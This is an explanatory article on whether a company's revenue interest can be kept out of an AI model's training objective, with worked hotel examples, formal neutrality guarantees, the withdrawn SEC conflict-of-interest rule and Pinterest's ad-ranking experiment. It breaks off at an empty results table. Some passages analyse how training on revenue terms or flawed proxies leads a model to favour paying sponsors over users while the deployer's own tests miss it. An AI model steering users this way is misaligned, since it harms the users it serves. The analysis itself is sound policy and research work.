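# Can a company's revenue interest be neutralized inside an AI model's training objective?

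## How a company's revenue enters what a model is trained to do

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a particular person, such as products in an online shop, videos in a feed or advertisements next to search results. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers in prose, but it makes a similar choice when somebody asks which laptop to buy or where to stay. The *deployer* is the company that operates such a system and earns money from its use, the *user* is the person who receives the output, and an *advertiser* is any business that pays the deployer for attention, clicks or sales. According to *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), a proposal for selling influence over the text a language model produces, advertisers want clicks and a return on their spending, users want helpful and coherent answers, and platforms want revenue without driving users away.

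The user's interests and the deployer's interest in revenue often coincide. When a traveler finds a good hotel, the traveler is content, the hotel has a guest, and the deployer earns a commission. The interests conflict when the option that earns the most is not the one that serves the user best. Engineers train a model by defining a number, called the objective, and using an algorithm to adjust the model so that the number is as high as possible. If the deployer's income raises that number, training can produce a model that serves the user less well but earns more, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The dispute is over whether technical methods can prevent this, and what a company would be promising if it claimed they did.

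### Scoring items in a recommender

A typical recommender works in two stages. A fast search cuts a large catalogue down to a few hundred candidates, and slower models then predict how likely this user is to click on each one, or to buy it. A formula combines the predictions into a single score. In its simplest form the formula is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each goal by a fixed number and adds the results:

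score = a × P(click) + b × P(purchase) + c × bid × P(click)

Here P(click) and P(purchase) are the predicted probabilities, the bid is what an advertiser offers per click, and a, b and c are weights that the deployer's engineers choose. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top few.

The part with the bid is a *revenue term*, a part of the objective that rises with the deployer's income. The other two parts usually serve as *proxies*, measurable signals that stand in for *user welfare*, or how well off the output leaves the user by some stated standard. A proxy can measure welfare poorly. For example, a click is good evidence that a headline worked but weaker evidence that the article was worth reading. A purchase may please the buyer, but it also earns income for a shop that takes a cut of each sale.

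Where advertisers compete for a place, the score also decides an auction. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" meant to maximize value for both advertisers and users, and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In a textbook auction of this type, one advertiser might bid $5 for an ad that the system predicts 1 percent of viewers will click, while another bids $3 for an ad with a predicted click rate of 2 percent. Each showing of the first ad is worth 5 cents to the deployer and each showing of the second is worth 6 cents, so the lower bid wins. The winner pays only what it needed to beat its rival, $2.50 per click. Weighting by relevance spares users some ads they would ignore, but a deployer paid by the click would do the same if it cared only about income, so the weighting alone is little evidence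 of concern for users.

### Training a language model on a reward

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of text. Later they train it with rewards. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring program gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program is often a second neural network, called a reward model, which developers train on human judgments about which of two answers is better.

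Clicks can take the place of those human judgments. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that writes advertising copy. Its developers took pairs of ads with known click-through rates and turned each pair into one example of a preference. They fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance that text A beats text B depends only on the gap between their scores:

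P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They then tuned the language model toward high-scoring text and compared it, in a live experiment, with a version that had only learned to imitate. The reward includes no dollar figure, but many advertisers pay for clicks.

A model that trains hard on a reward can drift toward text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty as the new model moves away from it. (Where the training is commercial, the reference model is the version from before the commercial training.) The usual measure of that movement is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback-Leibler, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible output y:

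KL = sum over all y of new(y) × ln( new(y) / reference(y) )

The KL divergence between the new model and the reference model is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows as the new model favors outputs that were rare under the reference model. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and gives the reward less influence. KL divergence measures how far the model's behavior has moved, but it does not measure harm. If the only change is the name of the hotel in one answer out of ten thousand, the average divergence is tiny, however much that name matters to the person who asked.

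### Two hotels, four points of entry

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a quiet room near the station. Hotel Alder is quiet and pays the deployer nothing, while Hotel Birch is noisier and pays a commission of $21 per booking. Before any commercial training, the assistant recommends Alder in 80 percent of its answers and Birch in 20 percent.

The most direct way for the commission to enter training is as an explicit term in the reward. Suppose human raters give the Alder answer 0.8 points and the Birch answer 0.6, and the deployer adds a fixed number of points per dollar of commission. At 0.005 points per dollar, Birch reaches 0.705 and Alder still scores higher. Birch overtakes Alder at a little under 0.01 points per dollar, and at 0.02 it reaches 1.02. The KL penalty limits the effect on the model's answers but doesn't always prevent it. In theory, training ends with each answer's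 probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1 and the commission at 0.02 points per dollar, Birch rises from 20 to about 69 percent of answers, a KL divergence of 0.57. The same training on the raters' scores alone would have cut Birch to about 3 percent. Raising β to 1 holds Birch to 24 percent even with the commission in the reward, but it also blocks most of the improvement from the raters' scores, since Birch would still make up 17 percent of answers without the commission.

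In *LLM-Auction* (2025), a language model learns to place ads inside its answers from training data that includes advertisers' bids. A second language model plays the user, and its feedback updates the reward model. The first model then writes five responses for each training sample, the reward model scores them, and further tuning favors the higher-scoring ones. The developers redraw the bids during training so that the model does not overfit to one bidding pattern. The reward includes a term for user experience, but it penalizes only excess ads and formatting errors. The paper lists checks for factual consistency and for the truth of an ad's claims only as possible extensions. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* also combines platform revenue and user utility in one objective, but uses it to allocate and price interventions on the network's internal activity. Interventions that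 degrade the answer cost more or are dropped.

Revenue can also enter through a proxy that rises with it, even if the training objective doesn't include commissions. A deployer might train its assistant to increase the time users spend with it, on the theory that people stay with a product they like. An assistant that names Alder at once ends the conversation in a minute, while one that offers a long comparison, a question about breakfast, and a list of neighborhoods keeps the user for ten, and each further turn is another chance to show an ad. Training on completed bookings raises the same problem if Birch, as a commercial partner, has a booking button in the chat and Alder does not.

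A sponsor can influence a model's answers without any change to its parameters. A language model's answer depends on its *context*, the text it receives before it responds, which may include the deployer's instructions and retrieved documents as well as the user's question. That text can include Birch's description of itself or a deployer's instruction to list partner hotels first. Sponsor text can also go directly into the reply. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) gives the example of an answer about a family vacation in New York City that moves from attractions to accommodation, transport and budget, so a different ad suits each passage. The paper's goal is a mechanism that approximately maximizes "social welfare", which it defines as the sum of advertiser and platform utilities. That sum excludes the user's benefit, which the paper addresses through separate requirements,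 such as that ads fit the surrounding text and cause no delay.

Finally, revenue can influence a model through the metrics the company uses to choose which version to launch. Two versions of the travel assistant might both be trained on user ratings alone, with one recommending Birch slightly more often by accident. If that version earns more per user in an *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system, managers might launch it for that reason. Enough launches decided this way can have the same effect as adding a revenue term to the training objective. Companies can base decisions on other metrics. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI justified expanding its advertising pilot by citing unchanged measures of consumer trust and a low rate of dismissed ads. However, it published no figures, and the decision concerned where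 to sell ads, not which model to release.

### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

Until recently, this was mostly a question about feeds and search pages. Assistants are expensive to run and many of their users pay nothing, while Google's advertising revenue exceeded $260 billion in 2024, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*. OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and low-cost Go tiers. The trade publication PPC Land reported an opening price of $60 per thousand views and a minimum commitment of $200,000.

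Advertising has grown fast since then. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it had reached an annualized run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) of $1 billion by 31 August. In October, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers to date, 89 countries, and over 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers as recently as late August.) The more expensive tiers remain free of ads. The best available estimate of how often other users see them comes from the search-marketing firm SE Ranking, which ran 50,000 prompts. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that ads appeared on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode,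 and that 14 percent of the ads did not match the subject of the chat.

ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer with a label, and OpenAI states that they do not influence it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ads are selected. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, looks up possible matches, and uses a specially trained language model to propose candidates. Filters check relevance, policy and budgets, and an auction then sets placement and price. The ad services, including their models and code, are separate from the system that writes the answer. This separation addresses whether sponsor text enters the answering model's context, but not which proxies that model is trained on or which metrics OpenAI uses to decide its next release.

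Ad formats are also moving closer to conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which businesses sponsor and users can chat with after clicking an ad. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will stay content with a labeled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in the conversation itself. This is a forecast, and OpenAI's stated policy is still to keep ads and answers separate.

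Google already runs ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and an October change to its privacy policy lets material from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts shape those ads (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). The separate Gemini app will probably carry ads too. Google DeepMind has advertised for an engineering director to build them, with models that combine clues from several messages to detect that a user may want to buy something. The listing also calls for paid content that users can clearly distinguish (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). There is no launch date (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*). *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, reports that Microsoft's Copilot also carries ads and that the AI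 search company Perplexity has dropped them.

A deployer that wants both revenue and users' trust has four broad options. It can combine revenue and user value in a single objective and choose the weights carefully. It can train the model to pursue revenue only while a measure of user welfare stays above a set level. It can require the system's output to stay the same regardless of who pays or how much. Or it can remove the revenue interest from training by keeping revenue data and metrics out of every decision that sets the model's parameters.

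## What a promise of neutrality could mean

Each of the four options supports a different promise of neutrality, and a company can keep any one of these promises while breaking another.

Their formulas share some notation. W is user welfare, measured from 0 to 1 by a standard the deployer must state, and E[W] is its average over users and requests. The letter x stands for a request and everything else the system knows about the user, and y for an output. The *payment vector* p lists what each business pays. If three hotels compete, and the second pays a $21 commission while the others pay nothing, then p = (0, 21, 0).

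### Four guarantees

The *baseline guarantee* compares the commercial system with a twin that the same company trains in the same way, but without the revenue term. Users may be worse off than with the twin by at most a margin m:

E[W with the revenue term] ≥ E[W without the revenue term] − m

With a margin of zero, the company promises that the revenue term makes users no worse off on average. A positive margin allows them to be worse off on average, but only up to that margin. Somebody has to train the twin or estimate how it would behave, since users normally never interact with it.

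The *floor guarantee* needs no twin. It sets a level F below which average welfare must not fall:

E[W] ≥ F

Engineers can build such a floor, F, into training as a constraint. The deployer may still trade welfare for revenue, as long as welfare does not fall below F.

Welfare does not appear at all in *payment independence*. For every request, every output and every pair of payment vectors p and q, the system must produce the output with the same probability:

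P(y | x, p) = P(y | x, q)

An exact match is a lot to ask of a large system, so an approximate version lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the deployer states in advance:

P(y | x, p) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x, q)

The inequality has to hold with p and q in either order, so it limits decreases as well as increases. Privacy researchers use the same form of bound, called differential privacy, to limit how much one person's data can change what a program releases. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain hotel in 20 percent of its answers when nobody pays. With ε at 0.1, no set of payments can raise that share above 22.1 percent or lower it below 18.1 percent. With ε at 1, the share could reach 54 percent.

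Under payment independence, an output that never appears when nobody pays must also never appear when someone does, whatever the value of ε. Paid advertisements therefore break payment independence by definition, and a deployer that sells them can promise it only for the rest of the page. OpenAI makes this kind of limited promise when it says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

*Training separation* concerns how the model came about. Let D be everything the developers train on apart from revenue data, and R the company's revenue records. Training must end with the same parameters whatever the records contain:

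Train(D, R) = Train(D, R′) for any two sets of revenue records R and R′

"Train" has to cover decisions about which version to launch as well as what the algorithms do. If managers choose between finished versions based on income, the public model's parameters depend on R.

### Three hotels

Suppose a traveler wants a single hotel recommendation. Hotel A is worth 0.80 to the traveler and pays no commission, B is worth 0.78 and pays a commission, and C is worth 0.60 and, for now, pays no commission. An assistant trained on accurate data without a revenue term always picks A, so the baseline is 0.80. The deployer considers promising either a floor of 0.75 or a baseline margin of 0.05. Here, both promises set the minimum value at 0.75.

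An assistant that always follows the highest commission picks B. This meets the welfare floor, at 0.78, but fails payment independence completely because the choice depends only on commissions. On the fiduciary view, the conflict would be wrong even if it left no user worse off. If C starts to pay more than B, the same assistant sends everyone to C, and welfare drops to 0.60, below the floor. A promise to meet the floor under today's payments is therefore much weaker than a promise to meet it under every payment the deployer might accept.

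Payment independence rules out only one cause of bad advice. An assistant that always picks C, perhaps because of bad data about the rooms, satisfies payment independence exactly and still leaves every user 0.20 worse off than the baseline.

Training separation also does not protect against sponsors after training. Suppose developers train an assistant on user ratings alone, and the deployer then sells hotels the right to put their own descriptions into its prompt. If hotel C pays to include a glowing description and the assistant relies on it, the assistant will recommend C even though no revenue data influenced its parameters.

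The reverse can happen too. Suppose the deployer rewarded last year's model for commissions, when only B paid them, and the model still recommends B to everyone. Changing today's commissions doesn't change its recommendations, so it passes a test of payment independence that varies payments after training, but it would fail one that varied them before training. A deployer that promises independence therefore has to state which test it means. The table uses the narrower meaning, in which payments change only after training. It compares every system with the same baseline of 0.80, the welfare that the assistant with accurate data delivers.

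| System | User welfare | Floor of 0.75 | Baseline margin of 0.05 | Payment independence | Training separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to follow the highest commission; B pays most | 0.78 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Always picks C because of bad data | 0.60 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Learned from last year's commissions; always picks B | 0.78 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
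| Learned from user ratings; follows C's paid description | 0.60 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The floor and the baseline give the same result in every row only because of the numbers in the example. If a fourth hotel opens that is worth 0.90 and pays nothing, the baseline rises to 0.90 and the bar to 0.85. An assistant that still recommends B then meets the floor but not the baseline guarantee. In a town whose best hotel is worth 0.70, an assistant that always recommends it matches the baseline but fails the floor, which no assistant there could meet.

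Some of the guarantees do support each other. Under approximate payment independence, average welfare is at least e^−ε times what the same model would deliver if nobody paid, or about 90 percent for ε = 0.1. This protects users little if the model always picks C, because they would get very little even if nobody paid. Combining training separation with exact payment independence gives a stronger guarantee, because the parameters are those of a model built without revenue data and the answers are those it would give if nobody paid. Unless the deployer adds other instructions to raise income, such as one to prolong conversations, the commercial system behaves like a twin trained on the same data, and the baseline guarantee holds against that twin with a margin of zero. Users may still do badly, because a twin trained on the same bad data as the assistant that always picks C also picks C. That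 assistant fails the baseline guarantee only when compared with an assistant that had accurate data, as in the table.

### What has to be settled before a test

None of the formulas can be tested until someone specifies its terms. For the baseline and floor guarantees, the first term to specify is whose welfare counts. The person who types the request may be an assistant booking for a manager or a parent booking for a family, and a rating from the person who booked may not reflect the opinion of the person who stayed.

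A small average loss can also hide large losses for a few people. Suppose A is worth 0.80 to every traveler, while B is worth 0.80 to nine in ten and 0.60 to the tenth, who sleeps lightly. Sending everyone to B lowers the average to 0.78, a loss of 0.02 that is well within the margin of 0.05, but each light sleeper loses 0.20. A guarantee for every individual would rule this out, but it requires a welfare estimate for each one, which deployers rarely have. A guarantee for named groups is a workable compromise if the deployer knows in advance which groups to name.

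Timing matters because a user's opinion when booking may differ from their opinion after the stay. It also matters across releases, because a company that compares each new version only with the last one can lose 0.02 each time, stay within a margin of 0.05, and be 0.20 below its starting point after ten releases.

The choice of baseline alone can change the standard a model must meet. In the example of Alder and Birch, average welfare by the raters' scores is 0.76 for the reference model, before commercial training, and about 0.79 for a model trained on those scores alone. A deployer that uses the reference model as its baseline therefore keeps an improvement that users would otherwise have received. The baseline system must also run without sponsor text in its prompt. Otherwise both systems follow C's paid description and score 0.60, and the test detects no harm.

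A promise of neutrality also needs to specify a level of statistical confidence. Suppose welfare scores vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a company compares two groups of 100 users. If the commercial version scores 0.02 lower, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.06. The company could truthfully report no statistically significant harm, even though its data were compatible with a loss twice the promised margin. A proper test of the guarantee requires the whole interval to lie above −0.05. With the same measured loss, that takes nearly 800 users per group, and about ten times as many to reach the same precision for the light sleepers alone.

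Payment independence avoids measuring welfare, but the deployer must still state which outputs it covers (the answer, the order of a list, whether to show a booking button), which payments may vary, when they vary, and how large ε is. The bound applies to every output and every payment vector, so a finite sample can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out.

The hard part of training separation is deciding what to include in R. Commissions and advertising income clearly belong in it. Clicks on ads probably do, and purchases or time spent in the app might, since both rise with income at many companies. A narrow definition makes the promise easy to keep but nearly meaningless, while a broad one excludes much of the data that developers use to learn what people want. The promise must also list the decisions it covers, from selecting training data to choosing which version to launch. Outsiders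 cannot check any of this from the model's answers alone, so the evidence has to come from the company's records.

### The SEC's attempt to require neutrality

The closest legal attempt to impose such a promise concerned investment advice. In July 2023, according to JD Supra, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted 3–2 to propose that brokers and investment advisers eliminate certain conflicts of interest in their technology or "neutralize the effect of" them. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that, whatever technology firms use, they should meet their obligation not to put their own interests first.

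The full proposal, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), includes a case similar to the hotel example. In an action against Charles Schwab settled in 2022, the SEC alleged that a robo-adviser, a program that manages clients' investments automatically, held a preset share of their money in cash. The firm advertised the portfolios as having no fee and as the product of a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The SEC alleged that the firm set the cash share at levels that guaranteed an affiliate a certain amount of revenue, and that clients could lose out when markets rose. The action was about the firm's failure to disclose this, whereas the new rule would have addressed the conflict itself.

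The proposed rule would have covered any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes" when a firm used it to deal with investors. This included language models, neural networks and even a spreadsheet that recommends how to divide savings between stocks and bonds. It excluded a website that only displays an account balance and a chatbot that only resets passwords. A conflict of interest would have existed whenever the technology factored in the firm's interest, directly or indirectly, however small the weight. For example, encouraging customers to trade more often would have been a conflict if the firm earned more from the extra trades.

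Firms did not have to eliminate or neutralize every conflict in this broad sense, only those that put the firm's interest ahead of investors'. They first had to find their conflicts, partly by testing the technology before they introduced it and periodically afterwards, and then determine which ones met that test. For example, an adviser's model might display the fee that the adviser would earn from an investment. The adviser could leave the model unchanged if the outcome was at least as good for the investor as it would have been without that information, but had to eliminate or neutralize the conflict if the model screened out good investments because they earned the adviser too little.

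To the SEC, elimination meant removing the interest or the technology's access to information about it. A firm could end its revenue-sharing deals, or delete the data a robo-adviser used to identify the firm's own funds. Deleting the data is meant to achieve payment independence, since a program without data on who pays has no direct way to favor them. The SEC said that replacing a firm-favorable factor with a proxy for it did not solve the problem.

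A firm could neutralize its interest without removing it from the calculation, as long as it did not bias the result. The SEC's main suggestion was a "counterweight". A robo-adviser that steered clients toward the firm's own funds could give more weight to cost and risk-adjusted returns until the firm's interest no longer came first. Firms could also have trained staff review the output before passing it on, but the SEC did not expect this to work where the technology dealt with investors directly, as a chat assistant does. Firms could check the result by running A/B tests with and without the factors that involved their own interests.

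In the three-hotel example, whether a counterweight works depends on its size. Suppose the assistant scores each hotel by its value to the user plus a bonus for commission. If B's commission adds 0.05, B scores 0.83 and beats A, which scores 0.80. Tripling the weight on user value gives A 2.40 and B 2.39, so A wins and the conflict has no effect on this choice. But if B doubles its commission, it scores 2.44 and wins again. Even with the original commission, B would win under the tripled weight if its value to the user were only 0.01 below A's. To work for every pair of hotels and every commission, a counterweight must prevent the commission from influencing the choice, except possibly when two hotels are equally good for the user.

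The SEC's examples did not settle whether an algorithm may break ties in favor of the option that pays the firm. Under the test for the adviser's fee, doing so is harmless because the investor does equally well either way. That test is a baseline guarantee with a margin of zero. Elsewhere, the SEC treated an algorithm as putting the firm first if it gave more prominence to investments that were profitable for the firm than to others "of equal or better quality". Such tie-breaking fails this second test, which is closer to payment independence. The proposal also allowed firms to weight other factors "so that biased data cannot affect the outcome", which is full payment independence.

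In one example, the answer depended on the firm's purpose, which none of the four guarantees considers. A firm might program its software to urge customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. Although this trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue, the SEC thought the firm could reasonably keep the message if its main purpose was to stop investors from overreacting.

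The SEC left most of the other terms open too. It set no numerical weights and no required frequency for retesting, and it left the comparison of interests to the "facts and circumstances" of each case. It used a legal standard of reasonable care instead of a statistical confidence level, so a firm would have been responsible for conflicts it reasonably should have found. The proposal also did not cover a firm merely considering its own interests when deciding whether to deploy a technology. The SEC's example was weighing a system's cost against its benefits, but the wording seems to let a company choose between two versions of a system based on revenue, which training separation would forbid.

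### Objections and withdrawal

The proposal drew nearly 100 written submissions, mostly from institutions and industry groups that strongly opposed it, according to SIFMA's *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors*. SIFMA, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, and also opposed the proposal. In its formal letter, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), SIFMA argued that existing law already protected investors and that the SEC had shown no meaningful gap in it. It also objected that the definitions covered routine practices, that the rule was too vague for firms to know what they had to do, and that the SEC lacked the authority to adopt it. Weighing the firm's interests against investors', it wrote, would be "impractical, if not impossible, to administer much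 of the time."

The questions of whether existing law was enough and how far the SEC's authority reached concern American securities regulation, but the complaint about vagueness applies to any promise of neutrality. A firm that wanted to comply could not have learned from the proposal how large a loss to investors was acceptable, or whether it could break a tie in favor of the product that paid it. The breadth of the definitions is a weaker objection because a conflict under the broad definition triggered only a duty to examine it, although examining every spreadsheet would be a burden.

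SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the proposal. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) asked how a firm could ever be comfortable that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. A/B testing answers part of this concern, because a firm that varies the payments and compares the outputs can detect their influence without knowing how the model arrives at its choices. But the firm has to know what to vary, and if its interest enters through a proxy such as trading volume, removing the commission data changes little. Peirce also doubted the SEC's estimate that a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours of work at first and 175 a year after that. She expected small firms to give up useful tools instead.

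Her deeper objection was that firms could not satisfy the rule by disclosing a conflict, which she took to mean that the SEC no longer trusted informed investors to think for themselves. The loan-market trade group LSTA (2023) also objected to losing disclosure as a remedy, calling it a break with decades of accepted practice. The SEC had already argued that automated systems can repeat a conflict faster and on a larger scale than timely disclosure can address. Disclosure alone would not satisfy any of the four guarantees. An assistant that recommends whichever product pays a commission still recommends B after disclosing that B pays one, although a user who reads the notice may look elsewhere.

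The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It was one of 14 proposals that the agency withdrew together (Calabrese and Gregg, 2025, *Impact of the SEC's Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Investment Management Clients*). In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said that it did not intend to issue final rules and would start with a new proposal if it returned to the subject. No firm ever had to prove under the rule that it had neutralized a conflict, so courts never had to decide what would have counted as proof.

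## The case for weighing revenue against user value

Engineers at ad-supported platforms usually handle the conflict by combining revenue and user value in one objective and giving revenue a small weight. A model then loses points when it sacrifices user value for money, and many of these engineers conclude that the revenue term is harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Pinterest, describes a weighted sum as common practice for ranking ads. According to the paper, a leadership team from several departments traditionally chooses the weights by hand, and the method remains popular because people can read the formula and see what it does.

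A better argument for weights than convenience is that they make the tradeoff between revenue and user value explicit. A platform that keeps revenue out of the formula still has to decide how many ads to show and where to put them, and each decision trades user value for money at a rate nobody has written down. If the rate is written as a weight, a manager can question it and an engineer can lower it.

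### One score for two goals

Let U be average user welfare, R the average revenue per user in dollars, and λ (lambda) the weight on revenue. The system follows whichever policy, or rule for choosing outputs, gives the highest value of

U + λR

The weight λ is an exchange rate between revenue and welfare. At λ = 0.1, the system will give up as much as 0.1 units of welfare for an extra dollar, so whether a weight is small depends on how many dollars are at stake. A weight of 0.01 is small for a 5-cent click but not for a $21 hotel commission.

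A policy lies on the *Pareto front* if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. For any positive λ, the policy with the highest weighted sum lies on this front, because a policy that gave users more at the same revenue would have scored higher. Engineers who raise or lower λ move along the front, so they never give up user value without gaining revenue.

Some points on the front never get the highest score, though, whatever the value of λ. Suppose a search page can have three layouts. With no ads, user welfare is 0.80 and revenue is zero. With one ad, welfare is 0.70 and revenue is $0.40. With a full set of ads, welfare is 0.60 and revenue is $1.00. All three layouts are on the front. At λ = 0.1 their scores are 0.80, 0.74 and 0.70, so the page with no ads scores highest. At λ = 0.3 they are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90, so the page with the full set does. The page with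 one ad never scores highest, because it outscores the page with no ads only if λ is above 0.25 and the page with the full set only if λ is below about 0.17.

On a graph of welfare against revenue, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Maximizing the score means moving that line outward to the last available policy it touches. If the front bulges outward everywhere, each of its points is the last one touched for some slope. Here the front has a dent, which makes it not convex, so the last policy touched is always at one of the two ends and never the layout in the middle.

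Showing the empty page to 60 percent of users and the full page to 40 percent yields average welfare of 0.72 and average revenue of $0.40, which beats the page with one ad. But this mixture takes 0.20 of welfare from each of the 40 percent, whereas the single ad would take 0.10 from everyone. A fixed weight also does not select that mixture. At exactly λ = 0.2, every mixture of the two pages scores the same, and at any other value the system shows one page to everyone. A slight change in the weight, or in what advertisers pay, can therefore switch all users from no ads to a full page of them.

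### How much users can lose

The main argument for a small weight is a short piece of algebra. Let U₀ and R₀ be the welfare and revenue under the policy that is best for users, the one with λ = 0. Let U_λ and R_λ be the welfare and revenue under the policy that maximizes U + λR. The second policy has the highest weighted sum of all, so its sum is at least as high as that of the users' best policy:

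U_λ + λR_λ ≥ U₀ + λR₀

Rearranging gives

U₀ − U_λ ≤ λ × (R_λ − R₀)

The loss to users is at most λ, the weight on revenue, times the revenue gained. The deployer can calculate this limit from its own accounts. It holds for any set of policies, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. If training doesn't reach the highest possible weighted sum of user value and revenue, the limit rises by the shortfall.

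Suppose x measures how far a page leans toward sponsors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and that user value is U = 1 − x² and revenue is R = x. The weighted sum U + λR is then 1 − x² + λx. Its slope, −2x + λ, is zero at x = λ/2, which maximizes the sum for any λ from 0 to 2. Compared with x = 0, user value falls by λ²/4 and revenue rises by λ/2. At λ = 0.1, user value falls by 0.0025 and revenue rises by 0.05. At λ = 1, user value falls by 0.25 and revenue rises by 0.5. In both cases the loss in user value is half of what the bound allows.

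Multiplying the weight on revenue by ten multiplied the revenue by ten and the harm by a hundred. User welfare is nearly flat around its peak, so a small shift toward sponsors barely harms users. This is the best reason to expect a small revenue term to do little damage. Many platforms choose from thousands of nearly equivalent items, and picking the more profitable of two equally good videos harms nobody.

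Harm to users can also appear suddenly. With only Hotel Alder and Hotel Birch to recommend, and no penalty for departing from the reference model, users lose nothing until λ reaches about 0.0095 per dollar, which is the 0.2 gap in the raters' scores divided by Birch's $21 commission. Just above that value, the assistant switches to Birch and users lose 0.2 on the raters' scale. The bound is also 0.2 at that point, so it allows for this loss, but a deployer that saw no harm as it raised λ would have no warning of the switch.

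The guarantee also covers only the average, so it can hide large losses for a few people, such as the light sleepers.

### When a proxy replaces welfare

No deployer observes U. It trains on a proxy V, which equals true welfare plus an error: V = U + e. Let e₀ be the error for the users' best policy and e_λ the error for the policy that maximizes V + λR. The same algebra now gives

U₀ − U_λ ≤ λ × (R_λ − R₀) + (e_λ − e₀)

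The new term is how much more the proxy overrates the chosen policy than it overrates the best one. If the proxy's error never exceeds δ in either direction, the new term is at most 2δ. Lowering λ does not change that limit.

For example, suppose the proxy gives credit for clicks on sponsored results, so that V = 1 − x² + 0.4x while true welfare is still 1 − x². At λ = 0.1 the system chooses x = 0.25 instead of 0.05, and users lose 0.0625, which is 25 times as much as before. Most of this loss would remain without the official revenue term, since with λ at zero the system would choose x = 0.2 and users would lose 0.04. The faulty proxy acts as a second revenue term with four times the weight of the first, but it is labeled as user value in the formula.

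The deployer could miss this in its own tests. If it compares the commercial system with one trained on the same proxy but without the revenue term, it finds a loss of 0.0225, because the second system has already lost 0.04. If it measures both systems by the proxy, the commercial one scores only 0.0025 lower.

Even errors that don't favor sponsors can cause problems, because the more thoroughly a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find outputs that the proxy overrates. Suppose a system chooses among ten outputs of equal true value, and the proxy's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the proxy overrates the highest-scoring output by about 0.15. With a thousand outputs, the average overestimate grows to about 0.32. An error rate measured on ordinary outputs, before optimization, can therefore be much lower than the error rate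 on the outputs that users will see.

### Pinterest's live experiment

Yang and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence of what happens when a platform removes user value from its objective. Pinterest ranks ads by a score that adds each ad's expected revenue to a weighted sum of predictions of how the user will respond to it. Any ad whose expected revenue falls below a minimum, called the reserve price, scores zero.

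DRL-PUT replaces the hand-set weights with a neural network that picks the weights and the reserve price for each request, based on the person's profile, past activity, and details such as the hour of the day. To keep the number of options manageable, the engineers limited each setting to ten values and tied related settings together, which left 1,000 combinations. They tried random combinations on no more than 0.5 percent of requests, and the network learned which ones earned the highest reward. People no longer set the original weights directly, but they still use their judgment to choose the weights inside that reward.

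In the main version, the reward is expected revenue plus a term called user value, a weighted sum of three predicted probabilities: that the user clicks on the ad, that the click lasts more than 30 seconds, and that the user converts, for example by buying something. The weights depend on what the advertiser pays for. For click campaigns they are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and for conversion campaigns they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. When the advertiser pays by the view, all three are zero.

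The team then tested other rewards on live traffic. The table shows how much each metric changed in the traffic segment that received the treatment, compared with hand-tuned weights.

| Reward | Revenue | Ad views | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
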